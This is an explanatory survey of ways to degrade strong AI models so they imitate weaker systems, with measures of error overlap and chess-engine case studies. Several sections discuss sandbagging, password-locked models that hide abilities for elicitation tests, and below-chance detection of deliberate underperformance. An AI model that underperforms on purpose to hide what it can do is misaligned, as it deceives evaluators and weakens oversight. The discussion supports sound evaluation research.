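# Comparing techniques for building degraded AI models that imitate weaker systems

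## What is a weakened stand-in, and what should it share with a weaker system?

A weakened stand-in is a strong AI model that researchers have deliberately degraded to take the place of a weaker system in an experiment. The weaker system, called the target system, may be a smaller model, an older model, or a less skilled person. The practice predates today's language models. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) describes programmers who made chatbots commit typing errors to pass for human, and proposes cutting the computing power an AI may use for arithmetic, which machines do far better than people.

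Arithmetic also shows why it is difficult to make a large model imitate a small one. A hypothetical test has 100 sums, each adding two two-digit numbers to a total below 100. Sixty need no carrying, and the other 40 require carrying a one into the tens column. A small model that has never learned to carry gets the first 60 right, but its answers to the other 40 are all ten too low. For example, it gives 75 instead of 85 for 47 + 38. A large model gets all 100 right. Lowering its score to 60 is simple, but it is much harder to say what else would have to match before it could replace the small model in an experiment.

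### Why not use a weak system?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves. They could not yet test this directly, so they used small models in place of human supervisors and trained strong models on the small models' labels (weak-to-strong training). On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models.

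Interest in weak supervisors has grown since. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes developers handing oversight to cheaper AI judges, which will typically be weaker than the systems they check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that oversight ultimately depends on human judgement, which is becoming its weak point as AI outputs get longer and more complex. A small model is only one sort of weak supervisor, though, and Burns and colleagues concede that its mistakes may differ from those people will make when supervising superhuman systems. An experimenter who uses a stand-in can at least try to choose which mistakes it makes.

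Other experiments need a capable model that appears weak. When developers test their models for dangerous abilities, part of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has but does not display by default. Testing an elicitation method requires a model with a known hidden ability, and natural cases are scarce. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise.

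One worry about weakened stand-ins is sandbagging, a term from competitive sport for deliberately playing below one's real ability. Definitions for AI differ over motive. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it simply as deliberate suppression of ability on an evaluation, while *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds the aim of obscuring what the model can really do. The broader definition is more useful for stand-ins. Under it, a large model that gets an addition problem wrong because it was instructed to give a weak answer is sandbagging, even if everyone involved knows about the instructions, whereas a model that gets it wrong because it cannot carry digits is not.

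Education researchers simulate pupils because studies with real ones cost money, need consent, raise privacy problems and lose participants, as Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. Simulated pupils also let trainee teachers practise without risk to anyone, and let test writers try out questions before a class sees them.

Sometimes the weaker system is no longer available. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic retired every Claude 3.x model between October 2025 and April 2026, and that OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1 and several others for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but requests to a retired model still fail. This can prevent researchers from repeating a study. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical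 AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers and found that 41.6% referred to a model with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication.

A small model may be useless for the task even if it is still running. Greenblatt and colleagues had to fine-tune theirs (train it further on examples) because it often made no meaningful attempt otherwise. If a model responds to "47 + 38" by listing more sums, we learn nothing from its response about how a weak adder adds.

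### Five ways to weaken a model

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The model uses these weights to turn a prompt into intermediate values, called activations, layer by layer, and then uses the activations to produce its answer piece by piece. Each of the five techniques interferes at a different point in this process.

Prompting changes only the input, for example by telling the model to "answer like a pupil who has not learned to carry". The weights and every ability stored in them stay the same. Prompting requires the fewest resources of any technique, and it may be the only one available to outsiders who can reach a commercial model only through its provider's interface.

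Training a large model on a weaker system's outputs changes its weights. The experimenter collects the small model's answers, including the wrong ones, and fine-tunes the large model to reproduce them. The change can be small and reversible. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model and trained a small add-on using the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They could then scale the add-on up or down, and setting the scale to zero restored the original model.

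Altering the activations changes neither the prompt nor the stored weights. The experimenter can add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, which pushes its behaviour in some direction (activation steering), or disable part of the network (ablation). *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reports that general abilities largely survive gentle steering but deteriorate as the steering gets stronger, until the output becomes incoherent.

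An early checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from partway through training, ideally from before the model learned to carry. Nobody has to remove or hide the ability, since it has not formed yet. The checkpoint has the same network design as the fully trained model, but it also lacks everything else the model learned later, which may include things the experiment needs.

Limiting inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer, weakens the model without changing its trained weights. The experimenter can allow fewer written reasoning steps, fewer attempts to choose from, or a shallower search. For example, a model that normally adds numbers column by column on a scratchpad might have to give the sum without writing out any steps.

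### Three levels of resemblance

The loosest standard requires only that the stand-in match the small model's score, which is 60 in the example of the 100 sums. Suppose the stand-in gets 60 by giving random wrong answers to 40 sums chosen at random. On average, it will then fail 24 of the plain sums, which the small model always solves, and solve 24 of the sums with a carry, which the small model never solves. A table of benchmark results would show the two models as equal, even though one would be right and the other wrong on nearly half the sums.

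A stricter standard is matching mistakes, which means that the stand-in fails the same items as the weaker system and gives the same wrong answers. If the weaker system answers 75 to 47 + 38, the stand-in must also answer 75. A simulation can predict which items are failed better than it predicts the wrong answers. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), language models simulated school pupils answering mathematics questions, and the results tracked how difficult real pupils had found each question rather well, with best correlations of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. But the most popular wrong option among the simulated pupils was also the most popular among real ones on only about 31 to 47% of questions, modestly above chance.

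Gan and colleagues turn both requirements into measurements. They compare the degraded model with a specified smaller one on overall score, difficulty profile (the success rate on items ordered from easy to hard) and the distribution of wrong answers. They count wrong answers only on questions the original model gets right, so that each mistake reflects a lost ability. They state that a match on all three measures would not make the two models internally equivalent.

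The remaining thing to match is the cause of the errors. The small model answers 75 because it cannot carry, whereas a stand-in might work out 85 and then subtract ten. The two would be indistinguishable over these 100 sums. The difference would show only when something changed, such as a new prompt, a word problem containing the same sum, or a request to mark somebody else's homework. The stand-in might then carry correctly, while the small model would still fail to.

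Greenblatt and colleagues offer working definitions that they call informal. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where "reasonable" rules out prompts that supply the ability themselves. For addition, "Add carefully" would be a reasonable prompt, but one containing the complete table of two-digit sums would not. An ability that returns only after fine-tuning does not count as possessed, even if very little fine-tuning would bring it back, so abilities that count as absent can differ in how easily they are restored. One successful prompt proves that a model possesses an ability, but no number of failed prompts proves that it doesn't, because the next one might have worked. A claim that a stand-in fails for the same reason as the weaker system therefore stays provisional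 in a way that a claim that their scores match does not.

Occasionally the answers alone reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* applies to AI a principle that clinicians use to test whether patients are feigning memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers on a forced-choice test scores at about chance, and scoring well below chance takes more knowledge. If each sum came with four options, a model that cannot add would get about 25 of 100 right, and one that got 2 right would almost certainly be using its knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them. But this detects only crude underperformance, because a stand-in aiming for 60 would score well above chance.

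Yuan and colleagues doubt that a language model playing a pupil will make errors for the same reasons a real pupil does. In what they call the "competence paradox", a broadly capable model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expertise still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and it applies most strongly to prompting, which removes none of the model's knowledge. They also give useful requirements for a simulated pupil. It should apply a misconception consistently wherever it is relevant, its errors should follow from the stated gap in knowledge and stay stable across equivalent problems, and it should perform at its assumed level outside that gap. For example, a pupil who doesn't carry and so gives 75 for 47 + 38 should also give 73 for 26 + 57, but should still get 42 + 36 right because it needs no carrying.

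Contrary to the competence paradox, conditioning a model to act weak might make less knowledge available inside it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) test this hypothesis against the rival hypothesis that the model retains its knowledge but uses it differently. They use Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as an input and predicts the moves of a player of that strength. Giving a model a skill level as an input, with the weights unchanged, is called skill conditioning.

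Not every experiment needs all three levels. A test writer who only wants to know which questions are difficult can use a stand-in whose wrong answers differ from the weaker system's. A weak supervisor needs to make realistic mistakes because a strong model will learn from them, but if the set of labels is fixed, it doesn't matter whether the supervisor could have done better. Matching the cause of the weakness would ruin an experiment with a password-locked model, because the model would have no hidden ability to elicit. The cause matters most when the conclusion depends on the stand-in staying weak while the experiment rewards it, retrains it or lets it argue with another system.

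### The attenuation problem

Chess researchers encountered the gap between score and mistakes early, because no human could beat their engines and the public wanted beatable ones. The usual remedy is attenuation, which means lowering a system's performance by reducing one quantity, such as how many moves ahead the engine searches or how long it trains. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, pointed out that nobody had good reason to think this made engines play more like weaker people. Enough attenuation will bring an engine down to any given player's score, but the engine need not resemble that player at any point on the way down. The attenuation problem, as they named it, is whether attenuating a strong system moves it closer to human behaviour or further away. For the chess engines they tested, neither shallower search nor shorter training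 produced a version that matched weaker players' moves in particular. Similarly, if the large model gets less and less room for reasoning, it will start to get sums wrong, but it won't necessarily get the carries wrong first, or be off by ten when it does.

### Weaker than what?

Their target was human players. A technique that fails for people may still work for small models, and vice versa. The term "weaker system" covers targets that lack different things.

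A smaller model from the same family is probably the weaker system most similar to the original model, since developers often build and train the two in similar ways. It is also the easiest to compare with a stand-in, because researchers can already run both on the same questions.

An earlier model may lack facts as well as skill, and making a stand-in ignore facts is a separate problem from making it less skilled. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that told models to answer as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. Three models, including GPT-4o, complied about 82.5% of the time when questions asked directly about later facts, but only about 19.2% of the time when the later fact mattered indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics will take place should say 2020, the planned year. Answering 2021 would rely on knowledge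 of the pandemic that delayed the Games. Two models that reason at length before answering did much better on these indirect questions, at roughly 50% and 70%. Training a stand-in on a retired model's outputs has a different practical limit, since it requires that someone saved enough of them before the shutdown.

A human novice is an even more distant target for a stand-in. People and models find different things difficult: Burns and colleagues note that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. Novices also learn, so Yuan and colleagues separate simulating a pupil's performance at one moment from simulating how the pupil changes under teaching. A stand-in fixed at a score of 60 out of 100 could do the first but not the second. *StudentSim* (2026) describes the validity of simulated students as an open question, and cites teachers who found them too attentive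 and too sophisticated in their language, faults that comparing test answers would not reveal. Still, weaker models and human novices have something in common. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, most of the models that were relatively weak at mathematics simulated pupils better than the more proficient models did.

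## How can one tell whether two equally weak systems fail in the same way?

Two systems that each get 60 of 100 items right may both be right on as few as 20 items or as many as 60. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves general limits on this overlap for a language model and its quantized copy, which stores the same weights less precisely. The number of items both get right is at most the lower of the two scores and at least the sum of the scores minus the number of items. Because this range is wide, a researcher has to compare the stand-in with the target system item by item.

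### Counting shared failures

The standard measure for this is error consistency, written κ (kappa). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to find out whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for how far two people agree when they sort the same cases. It needs only a record of which items each system got right:

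κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance, especially between accurate systems. For example, two unrelated systems with 90% accuracy will agree on about 82% of items. This expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. κ is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

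The small model that cannot carry fails 40 of the 100 sums. A stand-in with the same score has an expected agreement with it of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the stand-in fails 40 sums at random, on average it will share 16 failures with the small model, and both will be right on 36 sums. Observed agreement is then also 0.52, and κ is 0. If the stand-in instead shares 30 of the small model's failures and fails ten of the plain sums, both are right on 50 sums and wrong on 30. Observed agreement is then 0.80, and κ is 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. κ would be 1 if the stand-in shared all 40 failures, and −0.67 if it shared none, which is the lowest value possible for two systems that both score 60%.

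In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) model a stand-in that copies the target's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and succeeds at random on the rest, with the same accuracy as the target. They prove that κ equals the copied share. A κ of 0.58 is therefore what a stand-in would get if it copied 58% of the target's results and produced the other 42% independently of the target.

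### Why the scores must match first

This reading of κ depends on the two systems being equally accurate. Suppose the target gets 60% right and the stand-in, still too strong, gets 90%. Expected agreement is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. Because the scores differ by 30 points, the systems must disagree on at least 30 of 100 items, so observed agreement cannot exceed 0.70. κ therefore cannot exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29, even if the target also fails all ten items the stand-in fails. If the stand-in gets everything right, κ is 0 no matter which items the target gets wrong.

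As a model is gradually degraded and its score falls from 100% to the target's 60%, the highest possible κ rises from 0 to 1. A rise in the measured κ may therefore mean only that the scores are getting closer. Klein and colleagues say that κ can be interpreted straightforwardly only when accuracies match well, and they note that earlier work had compared people and networks with vastly different accuracies.

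Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people named the shape correctly about 78% of the time on average, while ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, did so 18% of the time. The κ between ResNet-50 and people was 0.068, compared with 0.331 between one person and another. But accuracies that far apart cap κ at about 0.12, so 0.068 was more than half of the possible maximum. Their broader conclusion that people and networks use different strategies does not depend on this test alone, since they also found a gap in κ on ordinary photographs, where both got about 96% right. However, errors were scarce on those photographs, which creates a different difficulty.

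### How many items?

κ depends on a handful of shared failures and is therefore noisy. To estimate the noise, Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping. They draw a new set of items from the original one, allowing repeats, and recompute κ. After many repetitions they take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. In their simulations this range still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items. With only the 100 sums, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0.42 to 0.75 around a measured κ of 0.58.

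They recommend at least 1,000 items per system, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. Very high or very low accuracy is a problem because a system may happen to get every item in a resampled set right, or every item wrong, which makes κ 0 and lowers the estimate.

In their re-analysis of a benchmark of 52 vision models, people still resembled one another more than the models resembled people, but this noise made every model's range overlap with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The same would apply to a ranking of degradation techniques. If a prompted stand-in reached a κ of 0.45 and a fine-tuned one 0.50 on a few hundred questions, nobody could yet say which was better.

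### Whether the wrong answers match

κ records only whether an answer was right. If the small model gives 75 for 47 + 38 and the stand-in gives 91, κ counts the sum as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a stricter measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which they used to study AI judges and weak-to-strong training. It has the same form as κ but changes both ingredients.

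Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products, then averages over all questions. Expected agreement becomes

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

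where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers coincide if wrong answers spread evenly over the available options. With four options it is one third.

Sums are not multiple-choice questions, so two unrelated wrong answers will hardly ever match. For open-ended questions like these, Goel and colleagues recommend a simpler version of the measure, in which observed agreement is the share of identical answers and expected agreement is the product of the two accuracies, here 0.36. The table below compares the small model that cannot carry with stand-ins that all score 60.

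| What the stand-in does | κ | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 40 sums at random, with random wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Shares 30 failures and gives the small model's wrong answers on them | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Fails exactly the 40 carrying sums, but with different wrong answers | 1 | 0.38 |
| Fails exactly the 40 carrying sums, always ten too low | 1 | 1 |

κ and CAPA rank the stand-ins in the middle rows differently. The stand-in that fails the same sums as the weak system but gives different wrong answers scores higher on κ. The one that misses a quarter of the failures but gives the same wrong answers on the rest scores higher on CAPA. κ is therefore more useful to a test writer, and CAPA to anyone simulating a weak supervisor.

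Because CAPA uses probabilities, it penalises uncertainty as well as difference. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. Both choose the first option each time, and it is correct only once, so their error consistency is a perfect 1. But one model gives its choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.6, so their CAPA score is 0.21. By the same formula, the more confident model would score only about 0.5 when paired with a copy of itself. Small models are often unsure, so even an ideal stand-in for one could score well below 1.

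Assuming that wrong answers spread evenly also overstates how closely stand-ins match their targets, because some wrong options attract nearly every model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined pairs of models on questions that both had got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give a third. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When a stand-in and its target both choose such an option, this is poor evidence that the stand-in resembles its target in particular, because models in general tend to choose it.

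In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimate chance agreement separately for each question. For each pair among their 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question coincide, and they count only agreement beyond that level. They also sample five answers per question from each model, which gives up to 25 pairings and captures mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. For the sums, a comparison with other weak adders would show whether "ten too low" is peculiar to the target or is the error most systems make when they cannot carry.

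### Which items are hard?

A difficulty profile requires less information than κ or CAPA because it uses only success rates on groups of items. A researcher can therefore compare a stand-in with a system whose individual answers no longer exist. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items. The target gets 90% of the easy items right, 60% of the medium and 30% of the hard, while a stand-in gets 60% in each group. Both score 60% overall, but the stand-in fails easy items as often as hard ones, which would look suspicious in a person's test results.

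The Rasch model makes that suspicion precise. It is the simplest model in item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on a single scale. If a system has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the probability P of a correct answer satisfies

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. If we set the target's ability at 0, its success rates imply difficulties of about −2.2 for the easy items, −0.4 for the medium ones and 0.85 for the hard ones. A strong model with an ability of 3 would then get about 99%, 97% and 90% right. Lowering its ability to 0 would reduce those scores by 9, 37 and 60 points. If the Rasch model holds, a genuine loss of ability should show this pattern,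 with success on the hard items falling first.

No single ability produces the flat profile. A 60% success rate implies an ability of −1.8 on the easy items, 0 on the medium ones and about 1.3 on the hard ones. But the Rasch model estimates ability from the total score alone, so the stand-in would get the same estimate as the target. The mismatch appears only when someone compares the Rasch predictions with the actual results in each group. This check needs fewer items than κ does. With 33 items per group, a difference between 90% and 60% on the easy items is already about three times its standard error.

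A poor fit to the Rasch model does not prove that a system is pretending, because genuinely weak systems can also violate the model's assumptions of one kind of ability and one order of difficulty for everybody. A small model trained mostly on code may do better on a programming question than on a history question that any schoolchild could answer. The researcher should therefore group questions by how hard they are for the target, or for systems of its kind, and should use separate data to do so. If "hard" means "the target failed it on this run", the target's profile will be steep by definition, and any stand-in's profile will look too flat in comparison.

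Difficulty also affects how one should read κ. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with ten people on silhouettes of objects, and calculated κ from the share of people who recognised each picture. The same idea can be applied to the three groups. Two systems that both have the 90/60/30 profile but otherwise fail independently will agree on 82% of the easy items, 52% of the medium ones and 58% of the hard ones. The average is 64%, which gives a κ of 0.25 only because both systems do worse on harder items. Computing κ within each group removes this effect and would give 0.

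If the flat stand-in fails at random within each group, its κ with the target is 0. Even if its failures overlapped with the target's as much as possible in every group, overall agreement would be only 0.80 and κ only 0.58. A mismatched profile therefore limits κ much as a mismatched score does.

### What would count as a close match?

None of these measures has a pass mark. In the shape-and-texture test, Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.711 between two image-recognition networks with different designs, more than twice the 0.331 they found between people. In *LAION-C* (2025), a later test with distorted images, κ between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. A κ of 0.35 would therefore be a very good result for a stand-in that imitates a person in such a test, since another person would do no better, but a failure for one that imitates a network.

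Any comparison therefore needs a baseline for how closely two genuinely weak systems of equal strength resemble each other on the same items. Athreya and Malladi used the average κ between pairs of their ten observers. Of the 45 models, 34 recognised silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other. The exact count is uncertain with only 80 images, for the reasons Klein and colleagues gave.

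For language models, the baseline has to come from pairs of weak models, because stronger models resemble each other more. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend using CAPA, a similarity measure. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group, leaving out models from the same developer. Similarity rose from the weakest groups to the strongest. A baseline taken from two strong models would therefore be too high, and a stand-in could fall short of it while resembling its target as closely as any real weak model does. The weakest groups come close to providing the baseline a stand-in experiment needs, although each covers a range of scores rather than a single score.

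The choice of baseline models also matters, because Kim and colleagues found more shared mistakes between models that came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. Some connections are not public. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no announced relationship between them. A baseline based on one such pair would be useless, so averaging over many pairs is safer.

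If the target is one particular small model, the researcher can also run that model twice, or retrain it from a different random starting point, and measure how closely the two results resemble each other. This gives a realistic maximum for how closely a stand-in could resemble the target. A stand-in that resembles the target only as much as unrelated weak models do may have captured only general weakness, while one near the maximum has captured much more of what is specific to the target.

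### Same mistakes, different reasons

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort any list into the same order by different procedures. Likewise, the stand-in from the table's last row gets a κ and a CAPA of 1 even if it can carry. To find out whether it can carry, researchers need other evidence, such as linear probes of the model's activations or a test of whether a simulated pupil responds to feedback as a real one would.

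Systems that fail in the same way must make similar errors only if those errors are consistent from run to run. If a system has a 40% chance of failing each item, independently on every run, two of its runs share the same mechanism, but the κ between them will be about 0. A low κ therefore counts against a stand-in only if the target makes similar errors when tested twice.

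## What happened when strong chess engines were weakened in three different ways?

Online chess provides an unusually complete record of how weaker players play. Players of all levels use the websites, which store each position, the move chosen and the player's rating. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues used these records to test how closely three kinds of weakened engine imitated ordinary human players. They limited how far ahead one engine searched, took copies of another from early in its training, and trained new networks on the moves of weaker players.

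### How the test worked

The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where a player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. The average rating is about 1525, and a player rated 200 points above their opponent wins roughly 75% of the time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built nine test sets, one for each 100-point band from 1100 to 1900, each with 10,000 games between players from the same band. They left out very fast games, the first five moves by each player (which many people know by heart) and any move by a player with under 30 seconds left. Each test set still contained about 500,000 positions.

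They then gave every position to each engine and counted how often it picked the human's move. Choosing at random among the legal moves would match it perhaps one time in 20. No engine could reach 100%, because even the same person does not always play the same move in the same position.

The average match is a poor measure of whether an engine plays like a weak player. Suppose that nearly all players make the same move in 40 of every 100 positions, such as recapturing a piece, and that weak and strong players choose differently in the other 60. An engine that finds only the 40 obvious moves will match both groups 40% of the time. If it also makes the weak players' choice in 12 of the other 60 positions, it will match weak players 52% of the time and strong players 40%, for an average of 46%. If it instead makes the strong players' choice in 30 of them, it will match strong players 70% of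 the time and weak players only 40%, for a higher average of 55%.

Strong players are also easier to predict, because engines tend to match good moves more often than bad ones. A match rate that rises with the players' ratings may therefore reflect the players rather than the engine. But this cannot explain why one engine does best on 1200-rated players and another on 1900-rated players, since the test sets are the same for both. A good stand-in for 1100-rated players should match them better than it matches anyone else, and better than a stronger version of the same engine matches them.

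### Searching less deeply

Chess engines combine search with evaluation, as Klein (2022) explains in *Neural Networks for Chess*. An engine tries its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates how good each resulting position is. It then works backwards to find the move that leads to the best outcome. Lichess offered eight levels of computer opponent by limiting search depth.

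McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Stockfish, then the computer world champion, at depths 1 to 15 and found that it matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every depth matched the strongest players most often. Depth 15, for example, matched 1900-rated players about five percentage points more often than 1100-rated ones. Match rates did not rise consistently with depth, since depth 1 had a higher rate than depth 5 but a lower one than depth 15. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost identical match rates despite differing considerably in strength. The strongest versions gave the best predictions for players of almost every rating, so anyone using Stockfish to predict a weak player's moves would do best not to weaken it.

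A likely reason is that limited search and human weakness cause different oversights. An engine that searches two moves deep finds every immediate capture its opponent can make but nothing further ahead. Klein half-jokingly describes people as jumping between lines, forgetting moves they meant to consider and then deciding by instinct. A novice can therefore miss an immediate capture and still spot a longer combination that looks familiar.

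### Stopping training early

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It starts with random moves and learns by playing against itself, so its early checkpoints are weak. McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose eight versions of very different strengths and labelled them with Leela's internal ratings, which are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

Among the versions made by stopping training early, the strongest matched up to 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but the weakest matched only 26% at best. The weaker versions did best on the lowest-rated players and the strongest did best on the highest-rated, as good imitations would, but the differences were tiny. The version rated 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Stopping training early mostly removed moves that players of all ratings would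 have made.

### Training on weaker players' moves

For the third technique, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine networks, called Maia, with a design based on AlphaZero's. Each learned from 12 million games by players in a single rating band to predict the human's move rather than find the best one. The amount of data did not keep Maia weak, since 12 million games of self-play are enough to make Leela superhuman.

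Each Maia network matched players best near the band it had learned from, usually one band above it. The table shows the band at which selected versions of the three engines matched players best.

| Engine | Version | Best-matched band | Match in that band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish | Depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish | Depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela | Rated 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
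| Leela | Rated 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela | Rated 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia | Trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia | Trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia | Trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia's lowest match rate was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That equals the highest rate that Leela or Stockfish reached on any group.

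Maia plays without search. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small tree search, its match with human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, later showed that the damage depends on how far the search may depart from Maia's own predictions. At each step, their search explores the move with the highest value of

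Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1)

Here Q is the move's estimated value so far, p is the probability Maia gives it, n is how many times the search has already tried it, and N is the total number of tries from that position. A large c keeps the search close to Maia's predictions, while a small c makes it rely mostly on the estimated values.

With c at 5, search slightly raised the match between Maia 1100 and 1100-rated players, from 51.1% to 51.3%. With c at 0.5, the match fell to 47.4%. Maia 1900 gained more from search, rising from 53.2% to 54.3% on 1900-rated players, and did best at a looser setting, with c at 2. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply. The amount of search may therefore be related to human skill after all, but only when the search starts from a network that, unlike Stockfish, already plays like a person.

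### How much do weakened engines share with weak players?

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also counted how often each pair of engines chose the same move. The weakest version of Leela agreed with Maia 1100 on 32% of moves, and agreement rose with each stronger version, through 39%, 48% and 54%, to 57% for the strongest. Stockfish's agreement with Maia 1100 stayed between 38% and 43%, with no consistent trend. If Maia 1100 represents 1100-rated players, weakened engines should agree with it more than strong ones do. Maia 1100 agreed with Maia 1900 on 65% of moves, more than with any version of Leela or Stockfish.

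Maia 1100 is an imperfect substitute for real players, since it matches only about half of their moves. It also always picks the move it considers most likely, so two Maia networks will agree more often than two people would. But comparing Leela's versions directly with human moves gave the same ordering, with the strongest closest to people and the weakest furthest away.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) retested the three engines on about 107,000 positions, divided into three groups by the players' ratings. It reports how often each engine matched the players' moves as the engine was made weaker.

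| Engine | Players below 1600 | Players 1600–1999 | Players 2000 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Leela 1500 | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |

Reducing Stockfish's depth from 15 to 3 lowered its match rate with the strongest players by almost four points and with the weakest by less than one. The shallower version was relatively closer to weak players only because it had become less like strong ones. Going from Maia 1900 to Maia 1100 raised the match rate with the weakest players by three points and lowered it with the strongest by seven.

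Leela's match rose clearly with the players' ratings in this retest but was nearly flat in 2020. The two tests probably used different versions or settings, because Leela 1500 did far better here than the similarly rated version in 2020. Both tests found no useful peak, so that result is more secure than the flat curves.

Most of Maia's improvement over Leela apparently came from learning from people of any strength, and perhaps partly from leaving out search, rather than from imitating weak players in particular. On the weakest group, Maia 1900 beat Leela 1500 by eight points even though it had learned from stronger players. Learning from weaker players added only another three points.

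### Mistakes and playing strength

Most human moves are not serious mistakes, so an engine could match human moves well overall but match the mistakes poorly. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore sorted human moves by how much they reduced the player's chance of winning. All the engines they compared matched worse moves less often, but Maia still matched more moves than Leela across almost the whole range, including blunders, which reduce the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

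Maia was much less useful for predicting when a blunder would happen, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that networks trained specifically to detect blunders did far better. The best of these was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, where guessing would give 50%, and 71.7% of the time when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. Some mistakes therefore depend on circumstances that are not on the board, and an engine that receives only the board cannot reproduce when those mistakes happen.

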